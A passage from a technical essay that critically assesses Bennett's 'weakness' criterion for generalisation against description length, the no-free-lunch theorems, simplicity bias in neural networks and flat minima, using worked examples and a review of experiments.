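where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This never falls as b rises. In the gate, u is 4, and b is 2 for {c} and 0 for {a, c}. If there is one requirement, {c} is compatible with probability 1/2 and {a, c} with probability 0. If there are two, the probabilities are 1/6 and 0. The weaker policy does at least as well for every k, so it also does at least as well when k is unknown.

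The 2023 formula is the special case in which each unseen statement has an independent one-half chance of being required. The policy {c} is then compatible if neither of the two statements it excludes is required, which has a probability of 1/4. The policy {a, c} excludes all four unseen statements, so its probability is 1/16. The original proof assigned these numbers to generalising, and they are correct as probabilities of compatibility.

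For continuous languages, the exchangeable result uses the measure of the unseen part of the extension instead of a count. As Bennett summarises it in his August 2026 paper, the probability of generalising never falls as that measure rises, and it strictly increases under a further condition that excludes degenerate cases. *The Wrong Razor* adds that weakness is minimax optimal over the exchangeable class, meaning that it gives the best worst-case guarantee within that class.

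The August paper proves a more specific version as Theorem 8, in the permission language, where a rule lists the answers it allows for each kind of picture. For every unseen context, the future demands a nonempty set of answers, with all nonempty sets equally likely and the contexts independent of one another. If a policy permits *a* of the |Y| possible answers in some context, it permits 2^a − 1 of the 2^|Y| − 1 possible demands there. Multiplying over the unseen contexts gives

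P(π is compatible) = ∏ (2^a − 1) / (2^|Y| − 1)

The numerator is the factor of the policy's weakness that comes from unseen contexts. The factor from observed contexts is the same for all correct policies, so ranking them by weakness or by compatibility gives the same order.

Bennett writes that this theorem concerns only future compatibility. The demands don't make every permitted output correct, and the policy isn't penalised for extra outputs. He notes that exact correctness would need an assumption about which outputs are forbidden as well as which are required.

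The cows and camels example shows the difference. For each of the two unseen pictures, the demanded answer may be "cow", "camel" or both, which gives nine equally likely combinations. The table compares three measures of success, and the last two count only the demanded answers as correct. The final column assumes that the learner must choose one permitted answer for each picture.

| Rule | Weakness | Permits every demanded answer | Permits exactly the demanded answers | Chosen answers are correct for both pictures |
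|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive rule | 9 | 1 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| "Cow" on sand, either answer for a camel on grass | 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Shape rule | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Background rule | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 |

The permissive rule excludes nothing, so it is compatible whatever answers turn out to be correct. The shape rule is compatible only when "cow" is the only correct answer for the first picture and "camel" is the only correct answer for the second. But each rule permits exactly the correct answers in just one of the nine combinations, which for the permissive rule is the one where both answers are correct for both pictures.

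The final column is also constant. Each answer is correct under two of the three possible demands, so a learner's choice is correct for one picture with probability 2/3 and for both with probability 4/9, however many other answers its policy allows. A weaker policy is more likely to allow a correct answer, but the learner is no more likely to choose one.

Compatibility is still useful when a learner can revise its policy. If the permissive rule is too loose, the learner can fix it by adding exclusions. A learner with the background rule has to withdraw an exclusion when it meets a cow on sand labelled "cow". Theorem 8 can therefore be read as giving the probability that a learner will only need to add exclusions, never withdraw them. That is a reasonable goal for a learner that expects more data. Compatibility also suits generative models, the subject of the August paper, because a prompt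 can have many good outputs and a model that has ruled some of them out cannot produce them. Neither benefit depends on identifying the feature that makes an answer correct.

Even for compatibility, the ranking of policies depends on how demands arise. Bennett notes that drawing demands from one pool of all context and output pairs can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are four unseen kinds of picture and six possible labels. One policy permits all six labels for the first kind and one label for each of the others, which gives an unseen weakness of 63 and 9 permitted pairings. Another permits two labels for every kind, which gives an unseen weakness of 3⁴ = 81 and 8 permitted pairings. If a single demand is drawn at random from the 24 possible pairings, the first policy is compatible with probability 9/24 and the second with probability 8/24, so the stronger policy is the safer choice.

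### The no-free-lunch theorems

The tie under exact correctness is one of the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert proved the version for supervised learning in the 1990s. If every way of labelling the unseen inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on those inputs.

Two unseen pictures, each with two possible labels, can be labelled in four ways. The shape rule gets both pictures right under one labelling, one right under two, and none right under the last, an average of 50%. The background rule also averages 50%, as does a rule that answers "cow" to everything, because any answer for a given picture is correct under half of the labellings. The training data can't help, because all four labellings are equally consistent with it.

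It is therefore surprising that, according to Bennett's theorem, one criterion can outperform others under a uniform distribution of tasks. His compatibility results don't contradict Wolpert's, because they use a different score. Accuracy penalises wrong answers, but compatibility only penalises a policy for excluding a required answer, so allowing more answers can never lower the score. If the score also penalises wrong answers, the nine rules perform equally again.

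The compatibility result needs the assumption that demands are uniform only in some cases. The permissive rule allows everything that the other eight rules allow, so it is compatible with every demand that any of them could meet, whether demands are uniform, heavily skewed or fixed in advance. In a full permission language, then, the weakest correct policy is always the most compatible one, however probable each demand is. The assumption matters when neither of two policies permits everything that the other does, and in languages that cannot express the permissive rule, which are the only ones in which weakness can yield predictions.

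Real tasks are not uniformly distributed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the correct labels for both unseen pictures follow shape, and the other three labellings share the remaining 10% equally. The shape rule then has a 90% chance of being exactly correct and an expected accuracy of about 93%. The background rule has a 3% chance of being exactly correct and an expected accuracy of about 7%. The permissive rule is never exactly correct, and a learner that follows it and guesses will average 50%. The shape rule is clearly the best choice, but it has the same weakness as the background rule, so the criterion cannot identify it as the best.

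Bennett's remark about cherry-picked tasks understates this difficulty. A learner needs to do well on the tasks it meets in its own world, which are a small and unrepresentative part of all the tasks its language can describe. Bennett's theorem is about the uniform average, so it doesn't establish whether weakness does well on that part, even if a criterion that does better on a few contrived pairs of tasks is not much of a threat to it.

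### Bennett's case for uniform tasks

Bennett defends the uniform assumption most fully in his thesis, where he calls it "eminently reasonable". He argues that any other distribution would be an unnecessary assumption about which tasks matter. He connects this to his view that existence is itself a kind of value judgement, because the environment preserves some things and destroys others. This process produces bodies that can store information, along with the vocabulary they have for representing the world. He seems to mean that selection has already built these value judgements into the vocabulary, so the theory need not add them again as a distribution over tasks.

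A uniform distribution is also an assumption, though, and what it assumes depends on the vocabulary. Under the assumption in Theorem 8, a learner that doesn't distinguish day from night gives a probability of 1/3 that "cow" is the only acceptable answer for a cow on sand. A second learner that does distinguish them has two contexts instead of one. Applying the same assumption to each context separately, it gives a probability of 1/9 that "cow" is the only acceptable answer both by day and by night. The two learners assign different probabilities for the same animals, although a uniform distribution is supposed to assume nothing. This is a standard philosophical difficulty for the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one.

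Independence between contexts is also a strong assumption, because it implies that the correct answer for a cow on grass carries no information about the correct answer for a cow on sand. A learner in such a world would be right to leave every unseen case open, as the weakest policy in a full permission language does. But people expect the label "cow" to still apply on a beach because they believe that only some properties matter to the label, and that the same properties matter from one setting to the next. Assuming a uniform, independent distribution rules out this belief.

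If selection has shaped the vocabulary to suit the world, that could explain how real learners do better than a uniform average. But the improvement would then come from whatever shaped the vocabulary, as it does for the learner that cannot perceive backgrounds. The uniform assumption would hold only for the tasks the vocabulary does not exclude, and Bennett gives no independent reason to expect those tasks to be equally likely.

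The thesis also offers an intuitive argument, based on what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. As the data become more demanding, fewer explanations fit them, so a model trained on enough data should converge on the process that produced the data. Bennett describes this as adding data until only the weakest policy remains. He suggests a learner could skip the extra data, choose a weakest policy straight away and get the same result with less work.

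The shortcut works for the gate, where adding the input {b} leaves only the policy {c}, which was the weakest from the start. But it fails for the cows and camels, where adding the two missing pictures leaves only the shape rule, which was tied for the strongest.

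## Weakness compared with short description

The best-known way to choose among rules that fit the same data is to take the simplest, a preference called Occam's razor. Applying it requires a measure of simplicity, usually description length. Bennett proposed replacing description length with weakness, so it matters when the two criteria favor different policies and whether either is better at avoiding spurious features.

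### Turning length into probability

Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978. A learner describes its data in two parts, first a rule and then whatever the rule gets wrong, and chooses the rule that makes the total shortest:

total length = ℓ(rule) + ℓ(data, given the rule)

When several rules fit the labels perfectly, the second part adds nothing, so the shortest rule is preferred. Suppose a learner has 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, and the background rule takes 20 bits to write while the shape rule takes 200. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background rule is preferred because it is 180 bits shorter. If some animals stand on the wrong ground, a learner using the background rule must list them as exceptions, and identifying each one among 1,000 photographs takes about 10 bits. The background rule therefore gives the shorter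 total description with up to 17 exceptions, and the shape rule does with 19 or more. Under Bennett's definition of correctness, a single exception rules out the background rule.

Code lengths can also serve as probabilities. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a string of codewords in only one way. The Kraft inequality states that such a code exists for a given set of lengths exactly when

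Σ 2^(−ℓ(h)) ≤ 1

The terms are positive and sum to at most 1, so each can be the prior probability of a hypothesis, its probability before any data arrive. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses this to interpret a complexity measure as a prior of 2^(−ℓ(h)), in which each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability.

Ray Solomonoff applied the idea to all computer programs in 1964. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (2025) describes his universal prior, which gives a program p the weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, because no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) builds a finite version from five instructions and a halt symbol. A program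 of n instructions takes ⌈(n + 1) log₂ 6⌉ bits, so programs of one, two and three instructions take 6, 8 and 11 bits and weigh 1/64, 1/256 and 1/2048. The prior for a behaviour is the total weight of all the programs that produce it. A behaviour can therefore be probable because it has one short program or many longer ones.

### Why a short rule should generalise

There are few short rules, so a learner that finds one fitting a large amount of data is unlikely to have done so by luck. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. Adding up this risk over all rules, weighted by length, gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

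(ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses the same penalty, ℓ(h) ln 2, in a bound for language models. With 1,000 photographs and δ = 5%, the guaranteed maximum error rate is 1.7% for the 20-bit background rule and 14.2% for the 200-bit shape rule.

The guarantee holds only for new photographs from the same source as the old ones. If all cows from that source stand on grass, the background rule and the shape rule both have low error rates there. The shorter rule gets a tighter guarantee against a high error rate on those photographs, which neither rule has, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a photograph of a cow on a beach.

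*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* accepts theorems of this kind but denies that they justify Occam's razor. The razor is about which hypothesis is true, and a model known to be false can sometimes predict better than the true one, for example when the true model has too many variables to fit from the available data. The objection applies to spurious features because the background rule is false but predicts well on its source.

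The philosopher Daniel Herrmann went further and argued that the same style of proof supports "anti-Occam" algorithms, which choose the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that he left out parts of the definition of an Occam algorithm that rule out anti-Occam algorithms. But they defend Occam algorithms as a practical basis for learning, not as a proof that simple hypotheses are more often true.

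*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a different, Bayesian argument for simpler models. A simpler model spreads its probability over fewer possible datasets than a flexible one, so it gives more to the dataset that occurs, provided that dataset is among them. The weakness criterion works in the opposite direction, since it ranks a policy higher for leaving more possibilities open. Suppose the permissive rule gives each answer a probability of one half whenever shape and background conflict. After ten such pictures whose labels all follow shape, the probability of those labels is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times higher under the shape rule than under the permissive rule. But both rules give the training labels a probability of 1, so this argument cannot separate them until conflicting pictures arrive.

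### Where the two criteria agree

In Bennett's formalism, the description length of a statement is the number of programs in it. Adding a program to a statement always reduces its weakness, so a statement is always weaker than any longer statement that contains it. In the NAND gate example, both criteria therefore prefer {c} to {a, c}.

Weakness and short description also rank the cow and camel rules the same way if length is the number of exclusions in a rule. The permissive rule needs two exclusions, one for each training picture, while the shape and background rules need four each. The permissive rule is therefore both the shortest and the weakest correct policy, and the shape and background rules tie on both measures. The background rule was shorter than the shape rule only when length was measured by the effort of describing the rules in pixels.

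The rankings can differ only when neither statement contains the other. In the earlier example, with four unseen kinds of picture and six possible labels, permitting *a* labels for a kind contributes a factor of 2^a − 1 to the unseen weakness. A policy that permits all six labels for one kind and a single label for each of the others needs 15 exclusions and has an unseen weakness of (2⁶ − 1) × 1 × 1 × 1 = 63. A policy that permits two labels for every kind needs 16 exclusions and has an unseen weakness of (2² − 1)⁴ = 81, so it is both longer and weaker than the first.

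### The counterexample of 2023

In Proposition 3 of his 2023 paper, Bennett states that minimising description length is neither necessary nor sufficient to maximise the probability of generalising. His proof combines his theorem about weakness with an example in which weakness and description length lead to different policies. The example has eleven programs and six statements, two of which are correct outputs. Its inputs are {a, b} and {e, b}.

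| Statement | Completes an input? | Correct output? | Permitted by {z}? | Permitted by {j, k}? | Permitted by {j}? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d, j, k, z} | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {e, b, g, d, j, k, z} | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {e, b, c, d, k} | yes | no | no | no | no |
| {a, f, c, d, j} | no | – | no | no | yes |
| {a, f, c, h, j, k} | no | – | no | yes | yes |
| {e, f, g, h, j, k} | no | – | no | yes | yes |

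Bennett lists two correct policies, {z} and {j, k}. Description length selects {z} because it has fewer elements, while weakness selects {j, k} because its extension has 4 members and the extension of {z} has 2.

The checks below apply Bennett's definitions, but neither he nor a published critic made them. The last column shows {j}, a policy missing from the example. It permits both correct outputs, excludes the wrong one, and is as short as {z}. Its extension has 5 members, so weakness would select {j}, which is also one of the two shortest correct policies.

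A more basic problem with the example is that the six statements do not form a language. By definition, any set of programs that can be true together is a statement, so every subset of a listed statement must also belong to the language. The printed list omits these subsets, which include the two policies and the two inputs. When they are added, {z} has 64 + 64 − 16 = 112 completions, because the first two statements in the table each have 2⁶ = 64 subsets containing *z* and share 16 of them. The same count over the four statements that contain both *j* and *k* gives {j, k} 77 completions, so the shorter policy, {z}, becomes the weaker one.

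The two policies also stop solving the same task. The policy {z} permits the statement {a, b, z} as a completion of the input {a, b}, but {j, k} does not. The task now has no correct policy. Only one of the two correct outputs contains *c*, so a policy that permits both cannot contain *c*. Such a policy must therefore also permit {a, b, d, j, k, z}, which is not a correct output.

This failure is more general than one faulty example. In a language that includes all the required subsets, the shortest and weakest correct policies are the same whenever every input has a correct output:

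1. Take two correct policies, π and π′, and any input i. The smallest output that π permits for i is i ∪ π, the programs of both combined.
2. That output is correct, so π′ must permit it too, which means that i ∪ π contains all of π′.
3. Anything in π′ but not in π must therefore already be in i. This holds for every input, and it also holds with the two policies exchanged.
4. Correct policies can thus differ only in programs that every input contains. Removing those programs changes none of the permitted outputs, and the policy that remains is contained in all the others, so it is both the shortest and the weakest.

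A counterexample needs an input with no correct output, which Bennett's definition of a task allows. Suppose the largest statements are {j, k, z}, {j, k, p, q}, {j, x} and {k, x}, and that the language includes all their subsets. The inputs are {j, k, z} and {x}, and the only correct output is {j, k, z}. The policies {z} and {j, k} are both correct, because neither can be true together with *x*. The policies {j} and {k} are incorrect, because each permits an output for {x}. {z} has 4 completions and {j, k} has 5, so the shortest correct policy is not the weakest.

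Bennett was therefore right that the criteria can disagree, although his example doesn't show it. His claim that the weaker policy generalises better when they disagree rests on his optimality theorem, whose published proof has the gap described earlier, and on his trials with binary arithmetic. The April 2024 revision of the paper still has the original counterexample, and Bennett's *Is Complexity an Illusion?* cites Proposition 3 as proven.

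### Can every policy be equally simple?

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* asks why simple rules tend to generalise if their length is irrelevant. Its Proposition 1 considers a learner with no abstraction layer, whose vocabulary contains every possible program. For any policy l, this vocabulary has a single program f that is true in exactly the same states as l. Bennett infers that l and {f} have the same extension, so every policy has an equivalent of length 1 and length cannot distinguish between policies.

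A small example (again not Bennett's) shows that the inference fails under the paper's own definition of an extension. Suppose there are three states. Program *a* is true in states 1 and 2, *b* is true in states 1 and 3, and f = a ∩ b is true only in state 1. The statements {a, b} and {f} are true in the same state. But {a, b} is a completion of itself and not of {f}, because it doesn't contain f. Four programs are true in state 1, so {f} has 2³ = 8 completions and {a, b} has 2² = 4. With a full vocabulary, replacing two programs with one equivalent program always doubles the weakness. Length is therefore relevant, because among statements that are true in the same states, the shorter ones are weaker.

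Bennett could repair the proposition by treating statements as equivalent when they are true in the same states. A single program could then express any policy, which seems to be what he has in mind. However, counting programs ignores the bits needed to specify which program is meant. Three states give eight possible programs, so specifying one takes 3 bits. Minimum description length counts those bits, and the Kraft inequality prevents all the codewords from being short. They can all be the same length, but then every policy has the same prior probability.

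Later versions of the claim come closer to this. Bennett's 2025 thesis repeats that all policies can take equally simple forms. *The Wrong Razor* instead states in its April 2026 abstract that, without a privileged abstraction layer, "intrinsic semantic length" no longer distinguishes between hypotheses and a selector that uses only this length becomes uniform. The June abstract omits that sentence.

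In Proposition 2 of the 2024 paper, Bennett explains the success of simple rules by confounding, where a common cause makes two things appear directly related. For example, people picked up by ambulances die more often because they are badly injured, not because ambulances kill them. Similarly, he argues, weakness makes policies generalise, and simplicity merely accompanies weakness in vocabularies that give weak policies short forms. In his example, the statements are {a}, {b} and {a, b}, and the shorter ones are weaker. But {a, b} contains the other two, so this would be true in any vocabulary, and the example doesn't show that a special vocabulary is needed.

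Bennett also argues informally that useful vocabularies will express weak policies briefly, because natural selection and human engineers both favour versatile systems and a large vocabulary takes a lot of resources to search. This is partly plausible, since languages do tend to have short words for useful distinctions. But "cow" is a short word because people often need to talk about cows, and this frequency of use would explain the success of short rules without reference to weakness.

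### Simplicity depends on the encoding

A rule's length depends on the language it is written in. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* gives the example of an equation that is simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. The June 2026 version of *The Wrong Razor* states more precisely that, on any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each hypothesis nonzero probability is within a factor of two of an Occam prior for some prefix-free code.

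A standard construction gives each hypothesis h with prior probability P(h) a codeword of length ℓ(h) = ⌈log₂(1/P(h))⌉ bits. Because the length is rounded up, the weight 2^(−ℓ(h)) is at most P(h) and more than half of it. The weights therefore sum to at most 1, so the Kraft inequality guarantees that the code exists. Suppose a learner gives the shape rule a probability of 60%, the background rule 30% and the permissive rule 10%. Their codewords take 1, 2 and 4 bits. If a second learner swaps the first two probabilities, the background rule gets the shortest codeword instead, so both learners can claim to follow Occam's razor while preferring different rules.

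A prior that favours weak policies is also close to an Occam prior for some code, so the result is not evidence that weakness is the better criterion. It does show that "prefer the shortest rule" rules nothing out until someone chooses a code.

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that changing the language costs only a constant. A universal computer can run programs written for any other computer if it first receives an interpreter, as the essay *Occam's Razor* explains. If U and V are two universal machines, the shortest descriptions of any data x satisfy

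K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. With enough data, the differences between hypotheses become much larger than c, and learners with different machines will mostly agree.

This reply doesn't help when a causal rule and a spurious rule fit the data equally well. In the earlier example, the background rule is 180 bits shorter than the shape rule. If the interpreter is longer than that, another language could reverse the order, such as one with a built-in word for "cow-shaped". A difference of 180 bits changes the prior odds by a factor of 2¹⁸⁰, and another million photographs of cows on grass would not change the odds further, because both rules predict those photographs equally well. The constant becomes negligible only if the data contradict one of the rules.

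*Algorithmic Temperature* treats the rate at which a program's weight falls with length as a further choice. In its framework, the rate depends on the type of machine, and Solomonoff's rule, which halves the weight for each additional bit, is at one extreme of the range.

The problem also affects agents that act on their environment. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that claims about the optimality of AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions, depend on the choice of universal machine. *The Wrong Razor* argues in its April version that a "natural" reference machine would not solve the problem, because the ranking of policies would still depend on the machine.

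Weakness doesn't change when the same statements are given new codewords, because an extension doesn't depend on how long its members' names are. It can change when the vocabulary does, and adding one program was enough to make either the shape rule or the background rule the weaker one. The June version's claim that weakness survives every recoding is therefore true only if recoding excludes changes to the vocabulary. Bennett argues that an agent's body fixes its vocabulary, so nobody can choose it afterwards. This makes weakness less arbitrary than description length, which depends on a codebook that a theorist can rewrite at will, but the vocabulary fixed by a body may still be unable to separate the causal feature from the spurious one.

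### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Neural networks are biased toward simple functions even when nobody designs that bias into them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list of outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

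To find out whether this bias helps, they varied its strength by changing the spread of the starting weights. In networks with the tanh activation function, a wider spread weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained the networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. Networks with the stronger bias did much better when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

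The bias has to be very strong to have this effect, because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. Even in the less biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than average, but complex functions were so numerous that the networks still tended to learn functions more complex than the target. The strongly biased networks tended instead to learn functions simpler than the target.

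That second tendency is a risk when the spurious rule is the simpler one. The stars and moons task of Geirhos and colleagues is probably an example. A weighted sum of pixel values can detect location, which their fully connected network learned, but it cannot recognise shape in general. The contrast with convolutional networks suggests that which rules are simple for a network depends on its architecture, much as description length depends on the language. Simplicity bias is only part of the explanation, because models sometimes learn spurious patterns that are no easier to learn than the relevant ones.

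The bias can also be wrong for a whole type of data. In 2025, Damien Teney and colleagues argued that it comes from the ReLU activation function, which most networks use, and that it suits image classification much better than learning from tables.

### Simple classes and simple models

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) criticise the common explanation that networks generalise because training favours simple models. They accept that training favours certain models, but question whether calling those models simple explains their success.

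Classical statistical learning theory supports a form of Occam's razor, but its theorems are about classes of models. The capacity of a class is its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, with enough data every model in the class will probably do about as well on new examples from the same source as it did in training. This guarantee holds even for a small class made up entirely of complicated models. The family of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity, although it has only one adjustable number.

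This guarantee does not cover large neural networks. In a 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, popular networks fitted randomly assigned image labels almost perfectly, which a low-capacity model class could not do. The same networks generalised well when trained on the real labels. Many researchers therefore explain generalisation by the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, such as its smoothness, small weights or short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues count the work of Mingard and colleagues among these explanations.

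They know of no theorem that links any of these properties of a single model to generalisation the way capacity is linked to it for a class of models. They conclude that "simplicity" is now invoked where a theorem used to be, which makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle. The closest candidates for such a theorem are compression bounds, like the one given earlier for short rules, but these are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions under a prior chosen in advance. Relying on them therefore still requires a substantive assumption about the learning problem.

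Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to justify the assumption without endorsing any. One is that the world itself is simple. They consider this too strong a claim to infer from the success of the methods it is meant to explain. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A more modest option is to defend particular biases for particular domains, as Robert Batterman and James Woodward do for images by pointing to the statistical structure of images.

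The explanation from data collection is the most relevant to spurious features. Data collection can also introduce simple patterns that mislead a model, as when surgeons mark suspicious moles or clinics use one scanner for patients and another for healthy volunteers. A bias towards simple patterns does not stop a model from using these.

The same criticism applies only partly to weakness. Weakness is also a property of an individual policy relative to a language, but Bennett's compatibility theorem connects it to a kind of success. The shape rule and the background rule are equally weak. Description length can break this tie, but it selects the causal rule only if that rule happens to be shorter in the learner's language.

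## Experiments that select models by weakness

The proofs do not settle whether weaker policies generalise better on realistic tasks, so much of the case for weakness rests on experiments. Bennett has reported three sets: trials with binary arithmetic in 2023, measurements on image classifiers in May 2026, and a study of generative networks in August 2026. He presents all three as favouring weakness, but none of them tested a causal feature against a spurious one.

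### Binary arithmetic

For the 2023 trials, Bennett wrote a small program that learned addition and multiplication from eight-bit strings, with four bits for the input and four for the answer. If the input is a pair of two-bit numbers, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 10 11 0101. Each operation has only 16 such strings.

In each trial the program deleted the same bit position from every string, and the task was to restore the missing bit. That bit could be in the input or the answer, so some trials required working out part of a number from the sum. The program then took a random sample of 4 to 14 complete strings as the child task. From the policies that were correct for the sample, it chose one of the weakest and one of the shortest, and tested both on all 16 strings. A policy generalised if it permitted exactly the correct strings.

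| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest policy generalised | Shortest policy generalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% (± 3.9) | 10% (± 3.7) | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% (± 6.4) | 13% (± 4.8) | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 68% (± 10.6) | 24% (± 9.7) | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% (± 2.6) | 1% (± 1.1) | 5.0 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% (± 4.5) | 8% (± 3.4) | 2.0 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% (± 6.1) | 21% (± 5.0) | 2.2 |

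The brackets give 95% confidence intervals in percentage points. With 10 or more examples, the weakest policy generalised two to three times as often as the shortest. With 14 examples, the gap was far too large to be due to chance.

The 2023 paper summarises these ratios as 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest policy, or "110−500%" of it. In August 2026 Bennett wrote instead that selecting by weakness "beat MDL by 110-500%", where MDL is minimum description length. But beating a rate by 110% means reaching 2.1 times that rate, and the improvements in the table run from 10% to 400%. Neither end of that range is very informative. The low end is a difference of one percentage point, well within the error. The high end compares 5% with 1%, or about 13 successes against 2 or 3 if Bennett ran his maximum of 256 trials there.

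The trials scored policies on exact correctness. When every parent task is equally likely, all correct policies tie on that measure, so the theorem about uniform tasks does not explain the result. Addition and multiplication are two very regular tasks among those the language can describe. The trials are evidence that weakness suited these tasks in the language the program used.

The program must have searched a narrower set of policies than the paper's stated language allows. The paper describes the possible statements as all propositional logic expressions about eight bits that use "and", "or" and "not". Taken literally, this includes a rule that excludes only the wrong versions of the strings already seen, which is weaker than any correct rule that excludes more. For an unseen addition, that rule would permit both values of the missing bit, so it would never generalise by the paper's definition,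 and the weakest policy would have scored 0% in every row for addition. The weakest policy scored 68% with 14 examples, so whatever narrowed the set must explain some of its success.

Bennett also measured the share of the 16 correct strings that each policy permitted. The weakest policy averaged 0.75 with six examples and 0.98 with 14, against 0.48 and 0.91 for the shortest. This measure ignores wrong strings, so a policy that permitted everything would get a perfect score, but it helps explain why the shortest policies failed. Any correct policy permits the examples it was learned from, so with 14 examples its share is at least 0.875. Of the correct strings outside those 14 examples, the weakest policies permitted about 84% and the shortest only about 28%. The shortest policies therefore usually failed by excluding correct strings, which a preference for weakness is meant to prevent.

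A policy chosen at random from the correct ones would have been a useful baseline. Without it, the trials cannot show whether choosing weak policies helped or choosing policies with short descriptions, as this program measured length, hurt.

A small sample can contain accidental patterns, such as a bit that happens to equal the missing bit in all six examples. A policy that relied on such a pattern would probably fail on the other ten strings, which may explain some of the failures. But the trials recorded only whether a policy succeeded, not which bits it depended on. The examples were also a random sample of the same 16 strings used for testing, so no cue was systematically reliable in training and misleading afterwards.

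### Flat minima and weakness in neural networks

Bennett ended the 2023 paper by calling for ways to maximise weakness in neural networks. An established rival hypothesis is that these networks generalise well when training ends in a flat minimum.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) intuitively describes a minimum as flat if the loss stays roughly the same across a wide region around it, and sharp otherwise. Researchers often measure sharpness by the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) reports that experiments have consistently associated flat minima with better generalisation,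 and that randomness in the training procedure is hypothesised to steer networks towards them.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the idea to work on description length by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993 and by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reasoned that weights in a flat region can be written down with less precision, so a network there has a shorter description and should generalise better.

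Flatness also shares a problem with description length, which is that it can change when the rule does not. Take a network with two weights that computes w₂ × max(0, w₁x). Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output the same. Suppose the only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, so that the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)² for positive w₁. At a minimum, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is

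2(w₁² + w₂²)

This is 4 when both weights are 1, and about 200 when they are 10 and 0.1. The second network is fifty times sharper by this measure, although it gives the same answer as the first on every input.

Bennett centres *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, released in May 2026, on this objection. He reports that rewriting a network's weights in this way can inflate the Hessian at any minimum a hundredfold without changing a prediction, and concludes that flatness cannot cause anything. He proposes that the real cause is weakness, which for a network is the volume of completions compatible with the function it has learned. Weakness depends only on what the network does, so rescaling the weights cannot change it.

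The objection shows that raw curvature is not a property of the learned function. But ordinary training never rescales weights so drastically, and it may still tend to reach flat regions for reasons that also help generalisation. Weakness similarly depends on the vocabulary and on the convention for which outputs count as permitted.

Bennett also offers two experiments. One uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Networks learn from examples in batches, and research on flat minima associates small batches with flatter minima and better generalisation. Bennett reports that what he calls the "large-batch generalisation advantage" shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training images to 0.02% with 60,000, although the earlier research associates the advantage with small batches. He infers that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data "is not a cause but a confounder".

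This inference is premature. Networks trained on 60,000 images classify nearly every MNIST digit correctly, which leaves little room for anything to affect accuracy. Other explanations also allow the effect of flatness to vary with the amount of data. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volumes of minima in networks trained on different amounts of data. They found sharp minima that generalise well but occupy so little volume that training is unlikely to reach them. Adding data makes these minima larger relative to the others. Weakness would also fail Bennett's test, because its lead over short description in his addition trials grew from 1 percentage point with six examples to 44 with 14.

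The other experiment compared 100 networks with identical architecture and training, so their differences presumably came from chance, such as random starting weights. On MNIST, generalisation correlated with weakness (0.374, p = 0.00012) and sharpness (−0.226), but had no detectable relation to simplicity (p = 0.848). On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the correlation with weakness was 0.384, and simplicity was somewhat predictive of generalisation.

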